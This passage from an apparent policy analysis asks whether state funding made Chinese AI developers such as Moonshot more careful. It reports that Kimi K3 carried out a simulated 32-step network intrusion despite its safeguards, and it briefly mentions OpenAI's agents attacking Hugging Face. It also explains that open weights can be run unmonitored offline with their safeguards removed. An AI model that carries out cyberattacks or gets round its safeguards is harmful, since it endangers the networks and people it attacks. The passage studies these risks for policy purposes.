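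The model's failure rate on the test therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it was still far better at hacking than the previous model, which had scored only 33 per cent. Removing the data eliminated about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and a model that is good at understanding and fixing software will be fairly good at breaking it, whatever data its developer removes.

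The decision was a change for Moonshot. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies had examined its earlier model, Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot published K3's weights within days of that assessment.

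In July, Moonshot released a model whose safeguards didn't stop it from hacking. By October, it had a state fund as its lead investor and a more cautious approach. There is no public report that the fund asked for this change, and the timing is weak evidence that it did. Moonshot had to choose the training data well before the October launch, and the date of the fund's investment isn't public, so the fund may have invested after that decision.

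Moonshot also had other reasons to curb its new model's hacking ability. The model was much more dangerous than the old one, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the announcement to growing fear that autonomous AI could make hacking worse. Moonshot may also have worried about regulators. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that same July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, and a developer whose business depends on releasing weights has good reason to show that it can do so responsibly. Moonshot's private investors could also have raised the issue. Interconnects names Alibaba as a lead investor.

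If documents show that the fund's contract mentions cyber capability, or that Moonshot's board discussed the data at the fund's request, this would be the first known case of a Chinese state investor making a frontier model safer. Without such documents, the reasons for the state-backed developer's caution are unknown.

### After the weights are out

A developer that keeps its weights private can keep controlling a model after release. It can block dangerous requests, close a hacker's account, fix a flaw for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Forkast points out that anyone with a copy can run the model on machines cut off from the internet, where nobody can monitor it, and can quickly remove its safeguards.

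One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory to run the model, and a criminal group could rent one.

A licence does little to prevent misuse of open weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached restrictive terms to K3's weights. Such terms can bind a company that fears being sued, but someone planning a cyberattack won't care about them. Removing harmful material from the training data is more useful because it still works after the weights are public. There is no filter to switch off, so an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material, which takes data, skill and computing power.

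Open weights limit what any shareholder can do. A golden share that covered releases would have to be used before the weights went online. If the national AI fund had bought all of DeepSeek in June 2026, it still couldn't have recalled R1, which DeepSeek had already published. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall makes a similar point about American policy, which relies heavily on safeguards that the developer controls.

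State funders have a reason to favor open weights. A private investor needs the developer to earn money, which is easier when customers have to pay for access. A government may care more about how many of its factories use the model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots cheaply, and that this strengthens the country's lead in manufacturing.

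State money didn't start the Chinese practice of releasing open weights. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open, and according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credit the example of DeepSeek, which a hedge fund was funding at the time. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the turn to open weights to the scramble that followed American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Outside China, privately financed Meta and mostly private Mistral have also released open weights. If Beijing restricts open weights, it will probably use regulation, which would bind Alibaba as much as state-backed Z.ai.

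### Other explanations for the gaps

Privately financed developers rank both first and near last in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic and xAI are both American and raised their money mainly from private investors, yet Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI. The state-owned Qatar Investment Authority has invested in both, so a small stake held by a foreign wealth fund evidently doesn't determine how a lab behaves.

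Differences in law explain part of the gap between American and Chinese developers. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, whereas China requires them to file their assessments with a regulator. According to the index, five developers published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A company that publishes because it has to isn't necessarily more careful than one that sends a similar document to a Chinese regulator. Legal pressure also doesn't always work, since Mistral hasn't published a framework despite European law.

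Language may widen the gap further. Six of the seven experts work in North America or Britain, and the seventh, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute gave the panel a guide to Chinese regulation to make the grading fairer, but a technical note in Chinese on a company's website is still easier to miss than an English safety report sent to journalists.

A developer's **size and computing power** affect how much testing it can do. Anthropic can pay specialists to spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a weapon. Z.ai has made heavy losses, and every chip it uses for tests is one it can't use for training or for customers. This makes its tied score with Alibaba harder to interpret. Alibaba is far richer, which should help its score, so state money might have made Z.ai more careful than a private company of its size would be. It's also possible that neither wealth nor state money affects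 safety.

**Distance from the frontier** matters because a weaker model has fewer dangerous capabilities for its developer to hold back. In the British and American tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the 32-step network attack on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Anthropic may have delayed models that year partly because its models were more dangerous. But Chinese models are improving quickly. Even without the cyberattack data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on the hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33 per cent, so weakness is becoming less of an excuse for not testing Chinese models seriously.

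Governments also choose which developers to fund. If a city prefers companies that already have good relations with regulators, the developers it funds will look careful even if its money didn't make them so. A city that rescues struggling companies will end up funding developers that have little to spend on testing.

### What a sound comparison would need

There are too few AI companies for a reliable statistical comparison of state-backed and private developers. If 80 per cent of private developers and 60 per cent of state-backed ones tested their models properly, researchers would need about 80 developers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 20 companies have signed the Seoul commitments.

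It would be more practical to follow the same developers before and after the state invests, and to count releases instead of companies. For example, a developer might test 2 of its last 10 models for dangerous capabilities before a state fund buys in, and 6 of the next 10. If a private rival under the same law went from 3 to 6 over the same period, the investment could explain only one of the four extra tests. The rest would probably be due to new rules or growing concern across the industry.

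Moonshot and Alibaba are the most promising pair to compare, because the national AI fund led Moonshot's funding round and may have real influence over the company. DeepSeek would be less informative because its state investors have almost no votes. Finding no change there would be weak evidence about the effect a stronger stake might have.

Researchers would also need a better measure than publication. An outside tester could examine each model before release, with the same time and access at every company, and record whether the developer fixed the problems found. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a start, but researchers can't use it to compare developers' safeguards, because the testers switched those off in the American models to measure what the models could do. The most telling cases would be models that failed a test before release, because researchers could see how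 long each developer delayed the release and whether any state shareholders asked it to wait longer or release sooner.
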